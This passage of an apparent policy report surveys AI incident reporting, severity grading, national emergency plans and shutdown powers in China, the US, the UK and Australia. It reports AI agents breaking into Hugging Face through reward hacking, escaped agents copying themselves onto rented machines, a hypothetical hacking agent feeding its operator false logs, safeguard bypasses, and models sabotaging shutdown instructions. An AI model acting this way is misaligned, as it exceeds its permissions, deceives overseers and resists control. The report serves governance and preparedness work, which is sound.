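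But developers would write the claims that later count against them, so they would have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency should check each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It remains open how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, and lawyers would surely fight over it. The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it would not have covered the containment failures of summer 2026, which happened during testing. Ortega allows that developers could write cases for internal use too.

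### Grading severity

An incident report that reaches an agency at night needs a severity grade so that the duty officer knows whom to wake. China has had a grading scheme since September 2025, when its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide takes ten incident categories from an existing cybersecurity standard and adds four severity levels. It covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. China's emergency law also uses four grades for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, based on how much they harm society and how far they spread, so the AI levels would be familiar to officials who have handled floods.

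Gomez and colleagues grade incidents differently. Their framework is a series of gates, and its purpose is to determine whether an incident needs an international response:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident? If not, discard it.
2. Do the rules exclude this area, for example military use? If so, discard it.
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even without harm.
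4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containment require countries to coordinate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident ends as "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard". Severe harm leads to escalation if containment also needs international coordination.

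Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten real or alleged incidents. They graded five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The framework worked best on sudden events with an obvious AI role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. In another case, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. One image might rate level 2 or 3, but grouping the images raised the grade to "escalate".

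That result is weaker than it looks. Neither the Grok case nor a similar one about psychological harm reached level 4 in any category of the severity scale. Each scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining these scores, so the escalations depended on the assessors' judgement. The same team designed the framework, chose the incidents and graded them. The test is good evidence of where such criteria fail, but it offers little evidence on whether two duty officers would give the same incident the same grade.

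### One incident through both schemes

Suppose a company sells an emergency-call assistant, built on a frontier model, to ambulance services in three countries. On day 1 an update makes the assistant rank some heart attacks as non-urgent. On day 6 one city suspects a link to two deaths. By day 15 the model's developer has connected six deaths in two countries, and by day 22 the toll is 60 across all three.

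On day 6 the case may not pass Gomez and colleagues' first gate, because both patients might have died anyway and a dispatcher also handled each call. By day 15 the fourth gate groups the six deaths under a single cause (the update), and the spread to a second country probably warrants an alert. On day 22 the harm is presumably at least level 4, and whether the incident escalates depends on containment. If the ambulance services run their own copies of the model, officials in three countries must get each service to switch its copy off, and the incident escalates. If the developer can undo the update everywhere by itself, the incident might remain an alert despite 60 deaths. Grading by containment makes sense for deciding whether to call foreign governments, but a country that used the framework as its only severity scale could badly underrate a disaster at home.

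Under the Chinese guide, two suspected deaths would presumably be graded at a low level and 60 at a higher one. An easy fix would not lower the level. But a grade based on harm already done is low on day 6, when switching off the assistant would save the most lives. A government would do better to grade the harm on a scale like China's and separately ask Gomez and colleagues' questions about shared causes and spread.

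California and New York might never receive a report. The assistant did not help anyone build a weapon or commit a crime, and it did not escape anyone's control, so the incident would probably not count as a critical safety incident under either state's law, even with 60 deaths. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would cover it once the high-risk rules apply, because systems that sort emergency calls are on the EU's high-risk list.

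### Too many reports or too few

Ortega's definition could easily produce more reports than an agency can read. Frontier models can now break into real companies' systems, so few developers could claim that theirs can't. They would have to claim that their safeguards work, and every successful jailbreak would weaken that claim. An agency could reduce the load by accepting reports of minor jailbreaks in a weekly batch and keeping the 24-hour rule for those that give users access to dangerous abilities.

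Some harms are continuous, so they don't fit reporting rules designed for separate events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An incident-reporting rule would either apply permanently to a harm like this or miss it. They recommend the approach banks take to fraud, which is to set a tolerated level of losses and escalate when losses exceed it. Developers would first have to agree on what to count.

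The American state laws probably have the opposite problem. An attack that harmed 10,000 people without killing anyone, and did less than $1 billion of damage, could fall below California's thresholds. The EU's rules for banks' computer failures are far more sensitive. Gomez and colleagues list several of the criteria in those rules, including more than 100,000 affected clients, over 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000. The first public evidence on AI reports should come from California's first annual summary of incidents, which the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as due on 1 January 2027.

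### Secrecy and silence

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. CalMatters (2025) reported that critics think SB 53 falls short, and noted that its transparency rules provide much less than full public visibility. California's legislators justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response. This is a fair reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, and confidentiality may also make companies more candid.

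Confidential reporting may leave other companies unaware of a danger they share. Each law lets its office forward reports to other parts of government, but neither provides a way to warn other developers. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report in July 2026, Anthropic might never have searched its own records. A short technical warning to other developers and testing companies, without the reporting company's name, would solve much of this problem.

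Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most early signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them. The legal penalties are also small. SB 53's maximum penalty is no more than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. New York's penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $10–30 million in the original bill.

The wording of the deadlines may matter more than the fines. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, which gives companies a reason not to look closely. New York's 72-hour deadline can also start when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so slow internal debate is a weaker excuse for reporting late. The EU's Code of Practice is gentler in that it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

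Employees are a partial check. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who warn the attorney general or federal authorities of a serious danger, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices strange traffic has to rely on the state's older, more general whistleblower law.

### Incidents that no developer can see

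Once a developer has released a model's weights for download, anyone can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't see how they use it. Ortega leaves such models for later research but suggests that whoever hosts the model could report incidents instead. Criminals who host it themselves are unlikely to do so. New York's governor acknowledged the difficulty in a signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. Under the memo, if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows.

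Developers can miss incidents even when their models are closed. One of Gomez and colleagues' ten cases was a set of Russian influence operations that used generative AI to produce fake news. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered it, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that it would have gone undetected if the only source had been data shared by developers, even if all of them had taken part. The first reports of a biological attack would probably come from hospitals, and the first reports of hacking from the companies under attack.

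California and New York let members of the public report incidents, but their offices must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. This is a poor way to set priorities, since a victim may notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did. The states could improve this with little effort by requiring same-day review of any report from a hospital, a utility or a company under attack.

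### From report to response

A government that learns of an incident quickly may still respond slowly. Ortega notes that American aviation officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania's governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation. An AI agency would also need people who can understand a report and investigate a model, but Ortega sets aside the question of whether the government would have them.

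None of the legal deadlines is short enough for a government to lead containment in the first hours. OpenAI's agents did further harm within hours of an alert, so even a report filed within 24 hours could have arrived after the worst was over. The developer therefore has to stop its own system, but the report still helps the government do what the developer cannot, such as warn victims, find copies on other companies' machines and prepare hospitals.

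Longer deadlines can undo even that advantage. If the high-risk rules had applied to the ambulance assistant and its provider had learned of the first deaths on day 6, Article 73 would have given the provider until day 16 to report them and the authorities until day 23 to act, a day after the toll reached 60.

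## National plans and the bodies in charge

Reporting an AI disaster promptly does little good unless officials already know which agency takes charge. By late 2026, China had written AI incidents into its national emergency plan and issued a response guide for companies. The United States had divided the work among many agencies, but its guidance on AI incidents was unfinished, and the task force meant to plan a response was two months old. The United Kingdom and Australia relied mostly on general emergency arrangements.

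### China

China could fit AI into its existing emergency management system, which has followed a framework called "One Plan, Three Systems" since the early 2000s. The "plan" is a set of emergency plans, including a national plan and plans for particular hazards and places. The three systems are the institutions that lead a response, the procedures that connect them, and the laws that underpin both. Zhang and colleagues credit the framework with clear responsibilities, quick mobilisation of resources and a duty to prepare.

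The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 brought AI into this framework by listing it among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Local officials and companies probably take statements from that level seriously. But the plan's entry on AI covers only monitoring and prevention, and does not specify who would respond to an incident or with what resources. Earthquakes are on the same list, and China has specialist agencies, rescue teams and decades of practice for dealing with them. It has had little time to build anything comparable for AI.

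In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued a more practical guide, China's first attempt at a structured playbook for generative AI emergencies. It advises companies that provide generative AI services to invest in preparedness, monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically, act quickly once they identify an emergency, and assess their response afterwards. A recommended national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk and also calls for providers to have mechanisms for rapid response.

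These documents leave much of the response to the company whose service has failed. This suits an incident inside one company, such as someone tampering with a chatbot's model, but it works less well for an escaped agent, which would be running on other companies' machines. Somebody would have to direct those companies too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security failures and were not designed to prevent catastrophes.

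Several Chinese bodies could claim to lead the response to an AI disaster. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers public-facing models and requires a security assessment before release. The national computer emergency team wrote a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework with TC260, and the 2025 version adds preventing loss of control as a principle. The Administration and the emergency team would both be natural choices to lead the response to a cyberattack. It is less clear which of them, if either, would lead if an AI failure killed people in several provinces and the response consisted mostly of rescue and medical care.

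Zhang and colleagues compare preparedness to fire safety and say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. Their main recommendations are therefore preventive: regulators should require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers keep safety policies. That priority is reasonable, but a country that follows it still has to prepare for disasters it fails to prevent. Published accounts give little information about the staff and money behind China's plan, or about whether officials have rehearsed it with an AI scenario.

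### The American action plan

The incident response section of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for planning so that, if AI systems fail, "the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". The administration wanted government and industry to add AI to the doctrine they already use for other incidents, and did not propose a separate emergency plan for AI.

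Much of this work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Under the plan, NIST is to work with AI and cybersecurity companies to account for AI in standards, response frameworks and responders' equipment, such as the "fly-away kits" of portable gear that incident response teams take to the scene.

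Building on existing plans makes sense when the damage is familiar, because the same engineers and investigators will respond whether or not AI caused it. But any flaws in those plans will carry over to the AI response.

Progress after the Action Plan was slow. Almost ten months later, NIST and CAISI were still asking whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from other incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which presented NIST's thinking at a workshop on 14 May 2026, proposed two categories of incident. In the first, somebody attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or poisoning its training data. In the second, AI causes harm through misuse or malfunction, as when a criminal uses a model to help make a bioweapon or a model fails in critical infrastructure. NIST and CAISI planned a separate workstream for each.

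Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The cause falls under malfunctions, the category in which Raunak and Cihon list "reward hacking", where a model finds an unintended way to score well on its task. For Hugging Face, however, it was an ordinary intrusion, except that the intruders were AI agents. Responders in such a case would need to use both sets of guidance together.

NIST writes guidance but does not run emergencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles operational cyber defence for most of the civilian federal government. The Action Plan also tells several agencies to update CISA's response playbooks for AI, and the department to set up a centre where critical infrastructure operators can share information about AI threats.

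### The gaps that CNAS found

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how ready the federal government was in November 2025. It calls the Action Plan an ambitious foundation but a "high-level blueprint". The paper divides preparedness into situational awareness (knowing what AI can do and what is going wrong), policy agility (changing rules quickly) and incident response, and finds problems with all three.

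The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for the next eight years. It released a draft update for comment in late 2024 but had not published a final version as of 1 November 2025. If officials add AI to the existing plan, they will be amending a document written six years before ChatGPT was released.

CNAS also found no AI counterpart to the Cyber Response Group, which brings together senior national security officials to deal with serious cyber threats. That group meets regularly, so its members know one another before a crisis. In a major incident, it can set up a temporary team to coordinate the operational response, as it did after the SolarWinds breach of 2020. CNAS proposed a similar standing group for AI, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The group would prepare options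 for specific scenarios and report to Congress, at first every three months.

CNAS also argued that the Action Plan improves the flow of information but provides no mechanism for changing policy quickly when the information is alarming. A typical federal regulation takes two to three years from proposal to implementation. The length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days that the administration spent preparing the plan.

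Preparedness can also weaken when a supporting law expires. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 helped protect sensitive information that companies gave the Department of Homeland Security, including from disclosure in lawsuits. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by the time CNAS finished its report. The lapse could have seriously hampered a response that relied on companies volunteering information.

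CNAS did find that CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which plans responses with industry, ran tabletop exercises on AI in June and September 2024. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis. The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir took part in the June exercise, with observers from Australia, New Zealand, the UK and Canada. The exercises informed a January 2025 playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents with CISA.

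The exercises are better evidence of capacity than a plan alone, because people from the right organisations had to work through a problem together. But they were about cybersecurity, and they were more than two years old by the end of 2026. CISA has since lost many of the staff it would need to put the lessons into practice.

### The order and memorandum of June 2026

CNAS had recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and funding it properly. The White House took a different approach. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 that directs agencies to develop standards and evaluations for advanced AI and to strengthen the country's cyber defences. The order and an accompanying national security memorandum followed the announcement of Mythos,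 an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability.

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* sets out how the two documents divided the work. Horizon runs fellowships that place technical experts in government. The main roles are:

- **Treasury** leads a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators look for software flaws, check them and decide which to fix first.
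- **The NSA** decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability.
- **CISA** orders civilian agencies to speed up their cyber defences, and helps states and infrastructure operators to get AI security tools.
- **The Department of Energy**, whose laboratories know a great deal about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, is to help provide secure computing and a test range for national security uses of AI.
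- **The Office of Personnel Management** creates a reserve of vetted outside AI experts for the government to call on.
- **NIST**, including CAISI, is only consulted, on the classified test and on the voluntary scheme through which developers share models before release.

The expert reserve could be the most useful of these in a disaster. A government that cannot hire enough AI specialists permanently could call on reservists, provided that it vets and trains them beforehand. But the reserve is still only a plan, so it would not help an agency this winter.

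The other measures mostly aim to prevent cyberattacks, which is understandable after Mythos. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the administration's record as one of leadership in innovation and cybersecurity. This focus on cyberattacks leaves other disasters less well covered. Horizon expects a biological emergency to involve a different set of agencies. The think tank IAPS welcomed several parts of the order but found that it left important implementation questions open.

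In the earlier example of a winter power cut, CISA would advise the power company and warn others, and the FBI would investigate the intrusion. The NSA would probably know the most about the model, and Treasury's clearinghouse might help distribute a fix for the software flaw. These jobs are fairly clear, but someone must also settle conflicts between them, such as when investigators want to leave a compromised machine running to gather evidence and the power company wants to wipe it.

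That person would presumably work in the White House, which coordinates the major initiatives in both documents, but Horizon notes that power there is informal and can shift quickly. The executive order gives no role to the National Security Council, which has traditionally handled problems that cut across agencies. For a cyberattack, officials could use the kind of temporary coordinating team they used for SolarWinds, but an escaped model that had not yet attacked anyone might not obviously qualify.

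Staffing is a more immediate problem. The order gave new duties to CISA and Treasury. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in the year before Horizon wrote, had no recent Senate-confirmed director and was on its third acting director. Treasury had done very little on AI policy six months earlier and was still learning the subject. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly drafted much of the order, has a few dozen people and had just lost some of its AI specialists.

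Some members of Congress wanted more explicit plans. A draft amendment dated 16 June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require a federal department to write preparedness plans for AI crises. The plans would set out how the department would coordinate with AI developers, operators of large computing clusters and other officials. The department would also have to identify gaps in its powers, relationships and personnel. It is unusual for a law to mention relationships, but including them is a good idea because a cloud company's night manager is more likely to act quickly for a caller the company already knows.

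### The Super Intelligence Force

Responsibility shifted again on 4 October 2026, when President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force is to consult AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

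Its charter reportedly calls for response plans and better capacity "under existing authorities", with a report due in 120 days, or about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. In early December 2026, it was too soon to judge the force by its results. The phrase "existing authorities" suggests that the force will organise the powers agencies already have and leave any new ones to Congress.

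If the force produces a plan naming one lead for each kind of AI emergency, it will close the largest gap in the American arrangements. An intelligence director has some advantages in that job. The June memorandum already made the director responsible for prioritising intelligence on foreign AI, and the director can see classified warnings that Treasury or CISA might not.

But intelligence agencies do not restart power stations or run hospitals, and the director does not command the agencies that help with such work. Clayton was also new to the post, and his Senate confirmation hearing took place only on 15 July. When the June order gave the NSA a central role in evaluating models, OpenAI and others argued that this work belonged in a civilian agency. That objection is stronger for disaster response, which depends on companies, local officials and the public trusting the government enough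 to report their own failures.

In under a year, CNAS proposed CAISI as the lead agency, the White House gave the main roles to Treasury and the NSA, and the president put the intelligence director in charge of a new force. Each choice is defensible, but a company that knew which agency to contact in May might have contacted the wrong one by October.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK government's National Risk Register describes plausible worst cases for acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response, such as floods, epidemics and failures of the electricity grid. It treats AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually weakens the economy, communities or national security. This makes some sense because AI can make many emergencies more likely or worse, from cyberattacks to disinformation. Listing it as a separate emergency would partly count the same dangers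 twice.

The difficulty is that emergency planners work from the acute entries, which give them a scenario and a sense of what responders would need. An AI-assisted attack on the grid would still fall under the existing entries for cyberattacks and power failures, so British planners would not be starting from nothing. An escaped model has no such obvious place, but the register could easily give it an acute entry and keep AI's slower effects as a chronic risk. (Whether registers are a good basis for planning at all is a separate dispute.)

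The AI Security Institute, Britain's best-known AI body, discovered its runaway tests in July 2026 and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, so the two organisations can reach each other quickly. But the institute mainly tests models, and in a larger disaster other departments would have to look after casualties.

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, is mainly about developing and adopting AI, with public safety as one of its aims. For emergencies, the government relies on its Crisis Management Framework, which makes particular ministers and agencies responsible for different hazards. Critics have called for the framework to name AI.

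Adding this line to the framework would take little effort. It would help most in the first hours of an incident, when nobody yet knows whether the cause is a hacker, a software fault or an AI model acting on its own. Without it, the agencies for cybersecurity, energy and health might each wait for another to take the lead. Even with the change, the government would still need people who can tell those causes apart.

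### A survey of 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the widest comparison of national arrangements, appeared in November 2026 from a programme of the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the team, which assessed 24 countries, including China, the United States, the UK and Australia. Thirteen were high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer.

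The team searched laws, official announcements, membership lists and similar public documents, and did not question governments. It looked for 130 specific facts, such as whether an emergency plan covers AI, and recorded a yes or no for each. It then used fixed rules to grade every country in 22 areas, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D. The results are counts of countries graded S or A, which the team describes as having "relatively stable arrangements". The cut-off was 31 August 2026, and exercises or responses counted only if they happened since the start of 2024.

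| Area | Countries graded S or A | What is enough for an A |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risk signals | About two-thirds | An official body with this job, a published risk report, and either regular reports or warnings |
| Incident response | About 40% | An emergency plan that covers AI; coordination rules, a review or a record of recovery; and an exercise or a real incident handled |
| Sharing information and exercising with other countries | Under 30% | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and a sharing agreement or joint notice |
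| Incident reporting | About a quarter | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling an incident |
| Controlling deployment | About a fifth | Rules for approving systems or reducing their risks, arrangements for stopping them, and a case in which officials intervened |

About 16 of the 24 countries have fairly stable arrangements for monitoring, but only about ten have them for response and about six for reporting. This pattern is plausible, because governments find it easier to publish reports about AI risk than to build channels for receiving reports of problems or to stop a running system. Qiao and colleagues conclude that detection, response and review need to be better connected.

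A country can earn an A for monitoring with an office that publishes an annual risk report and a few warnings. The UK institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 systems, is valuable and presumably counts. But a duty officer would not learn from an annual report or a general warning that an agent was copying itself onto rented machines that night.

The team chose countries partly because public information about them was available, and warns against extending the findings to others. Governments that publish more probably have better arrangements on average, so the worldwide shares could well be lower. The figures could also understate preparedness in the countries studied, because the team treats a missing document as a "no" and a government may keep its emergency plans secret. The assessment excludes military uses of AI.

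A country's grade may reflect work done outside its national government. EU regulations count towards the grades of France, Germany and Italy, and state laws can also count, so California's reporting office might raise the US grade even though there is no federal equivalent. Including these laws is fair when describing the rules that companies face, but it makes the grades less useful for judging whether a national government could manage an emergency.

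### Why a plan on paper may overstate capacity

A country can earn an A for incident response, or even an S, without ever having held an exercise. Suppose a government adds a page on AI to its cyber emergency plan and names three ministries that must consult one another. A regulator then handles a case in which a chatbot leaked users' personal data. The plan, the coordination rule and the response to a real incident are enough for an A. Credit for a response does not depend on the incident's size, so handling one leak counts as much as handling a blackout.

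Qiao and colleagues deserve credit for publishing their criteria in enough detail for anyone to see this, and for not treating the adoption of a rule as proof that someone has carried it out. Even so, the 40 per cent figure is best read as the share of these countries that have a plan and some sign of activity. The share that could handle a mid-scale AI disaster is probably smaller.

The United States is an example of how a government can keep a plan while losing the capacity to carry it out. Its cyber response plan aged, the law protecting shared information expired, and a third of CISA's staff left. Checking only whether a plan exists could have missed all of these changes. A government can look better prepared each year because it has more documents, even as it loses the people who know how to use them.

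Hugging Face announced its break-in six weeks after the June 2026 order, yet no agency appears to have helped with the containment. The companies may not have needed help, so the episode doesn't show whether the new arrangements work. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS argued in *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) that later failures will have far greater consequences as models improve.

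A low grade can also understate how prepared a country is. The survey counts only rules and channels that specifically mention AI and leaves out general cybersecurity law, so it misses most of the people who would respond to a blackout or an epidemic, such as grid engineers, nurses and ordinary cybersecurity teams. If its engineers had recently practised restarting the grid by hand, a country with a D for AI incident response might handle the winter power cut better than one with an A.

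Existing services would be much less help with an escaped model. Few officials have had to find a program hidden on rented computers in several countries, or judge whether every copy is gone. The lack of an AI plan is a real weakness in this case, and an unrehearsed plan is only slightly better. A government could learn more about its readiness from one unannounced phone call at night than from rereading its plan. The caller would report an escaped model and note who answered, whether that person knew which agency was in charge, and how long it took to reach someone at each large cloud company.

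## Emergency powers to demand information, restrict a model or shut it down

An official who knows whom to call at a cloud company about an escaped model still needs the legal power to make the company act. By early December 2026, neither the United Kingdom nor the United States had passed a law written for that situation, so officials would have to rely on older emergency laws, which cover some AI disasters but not others. Legislators in both countries had proposed new powers, but the proposals differ on who should decide to use them, how soon a judge should get involved and how serious the situation must be before they can be used.

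### What a government might need in the first hours

Five powers could matter before the end of the first day:

- **Demand information**, such as where a model is running, who is using it and what its logs show.
- **Order the developer to act**, for example by halting an agent or cancelling its passwords.
- **Restrict access** to the model for some users or some purposes.
- **Cut off computing power** by making a cloud company suspend the machines.
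- **Close a data centre** by disconnecting it from the internet or from electricity.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible responses to an out-of-control AI, from monitoring up to cutting grid power. Each step can fail for its own reason. A developer cannot shut down copies on machines it does not control. A data centre's operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. Disconnecting a site from the internet means reaching many private companies, and missing one leaves a path open. Cutting grid power is the least precise and most costly step, and it may not work. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

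In Colgan and colleagues' main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it on leased machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, so ordering the developer to shut it down would achieve nothing. Colgan and colleagues think a legal power to disconnect matters most in middling cases like this one, since officials facing the end of civilisation would probably ignore legal obstacles.

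### Existing law in the United Kingdom

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is Britain's broadest emergency law. Part 2 of the act lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries and disruption to communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water or energy. Ministers can also act when an emergency is about to occur.

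Emergency regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can do, including confiscating property and creating new offences. A minister could in principle use them to demand a developer's logs, make a data centre switch off certain machines or ban access to a model. The regulations must be proportionate. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even with approval, although the government can then make new ones.

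The act is a last resort. Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that ordinary law might be too slow or too weak. They did not use Part 2 even in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new act. An attack that cut off power to several million homes in winter would easily qualify as an emergency. An escaped model that had not yet hurt anyone would be a harder case, because ministers would have to establish what harm it threatened.

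Unless officials had drafted the regulations beforehand, they would also have to write technical law during the incident. The regulations can carry a prison sentence of at most three months. British regulations could cut off a model's British users, but they could hardly force a company with no staff in the country to switch off machines in Virginia.

### Existing law in the United States

American emergency powers are spread across several laws, and each was written for a different problem.

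The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies once the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and demand records about them. This would cover foreign criminals who rent American machines to run attack agents. In January 2021 President Trump used IEEPA to order rules requiring cloud companies to check foreign customers' identities. The act would not cover a failure of an American company's model on American servers. It also exempts "informational materials". A federal judge relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when blocking a ban on the video app TikTok, and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify too.

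The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities and make companies prioritise certain orders for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. President Biden used the act's information-gathering power in October 2023 to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, and President Trump revoked his executive order in January 2025. The president could probably use the act to demand information in an emergency, and could use it to reserve cloud computers for defenders. But Congress wrote the act to secure production, so using it to stop a company from running its own model would be new, and the company would surely contest it. Most of the act is temporary, so these powers depend on Congress renewing it.

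Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president, in a proclaimed national emergency, to close radio stations and other devices that emit radio waves. The president must proclaim a war or a threat of war to close facilities for "wire communication", which is closer to how a data centre connects to the internet. A malfunctioning model with no enemy behind it would hardly meet that condition, and a court might not accept that a data centre is a communication facility. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for forced disconnection as "ill-suited, untested, or both".

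They conclude that if private firms refuse to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. In a partial precedent from April 2021, a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned servers without asking each owner first. A similar warrant might cover the copies of an escaped agent if investigators could say where the copies were.

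Export law has already led a company to take frontier models offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

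The episode shows that the US government can stop a commercial model without a new law. But the export controls caused a general shutdown only because Anthropic had no nationality check, and a developer that had one could have kept serving Americans. Export controls are the fastest existing power and among the hardest to challenge, because Congress has exempted most decisions under them from ordinary judicial review.

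### Two proposals for Britain

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published proposals for the UK's planned AI bill in September 2025. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes the centre's judgement that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Under the proposals, the government could obtain information from AI companies in an acute incident, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. A bill would have to settle how long an order could last, who would review it and what penalty a company would face for ignoring it. When the centre published its proposals, the government had not announced the bill's scope or a consultation date.

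Ministers could arguably do all of this already under the Civil Contingencies Act, so the centre's claim may be too strong as a statement about law, but it is more convincing about speed. With a standing power to direct AI companies, ministers would not first have to prove that no other law was adequate, and companies could prepare for orders whose form they already knew. TIME suggested that the approach could spread to other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies. Such countries can restrict access at home whether or not the developer cooperates.

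Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a more drastic power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, the amendment would let the secretary of state turn off AI systems or whole data centres if there were a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. Ministers would have to give the operator as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. A closed data centre could reopen only after its operator had taken steps to reduce the risk and begun monitoring for incidents.

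The amendment's best feature is that it also requires data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and to hold regular emergency exercises. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. A data centre that had practised switching off one customer's machines would be less likely to have to close altogether.

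Eleven MPs, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it. The bill had reached report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026 and was carried over into the 2026–27 session, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. It had not become law by early December.

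The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, stop them from producing answers, and cut off particular users. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a company to use that ability after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

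- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
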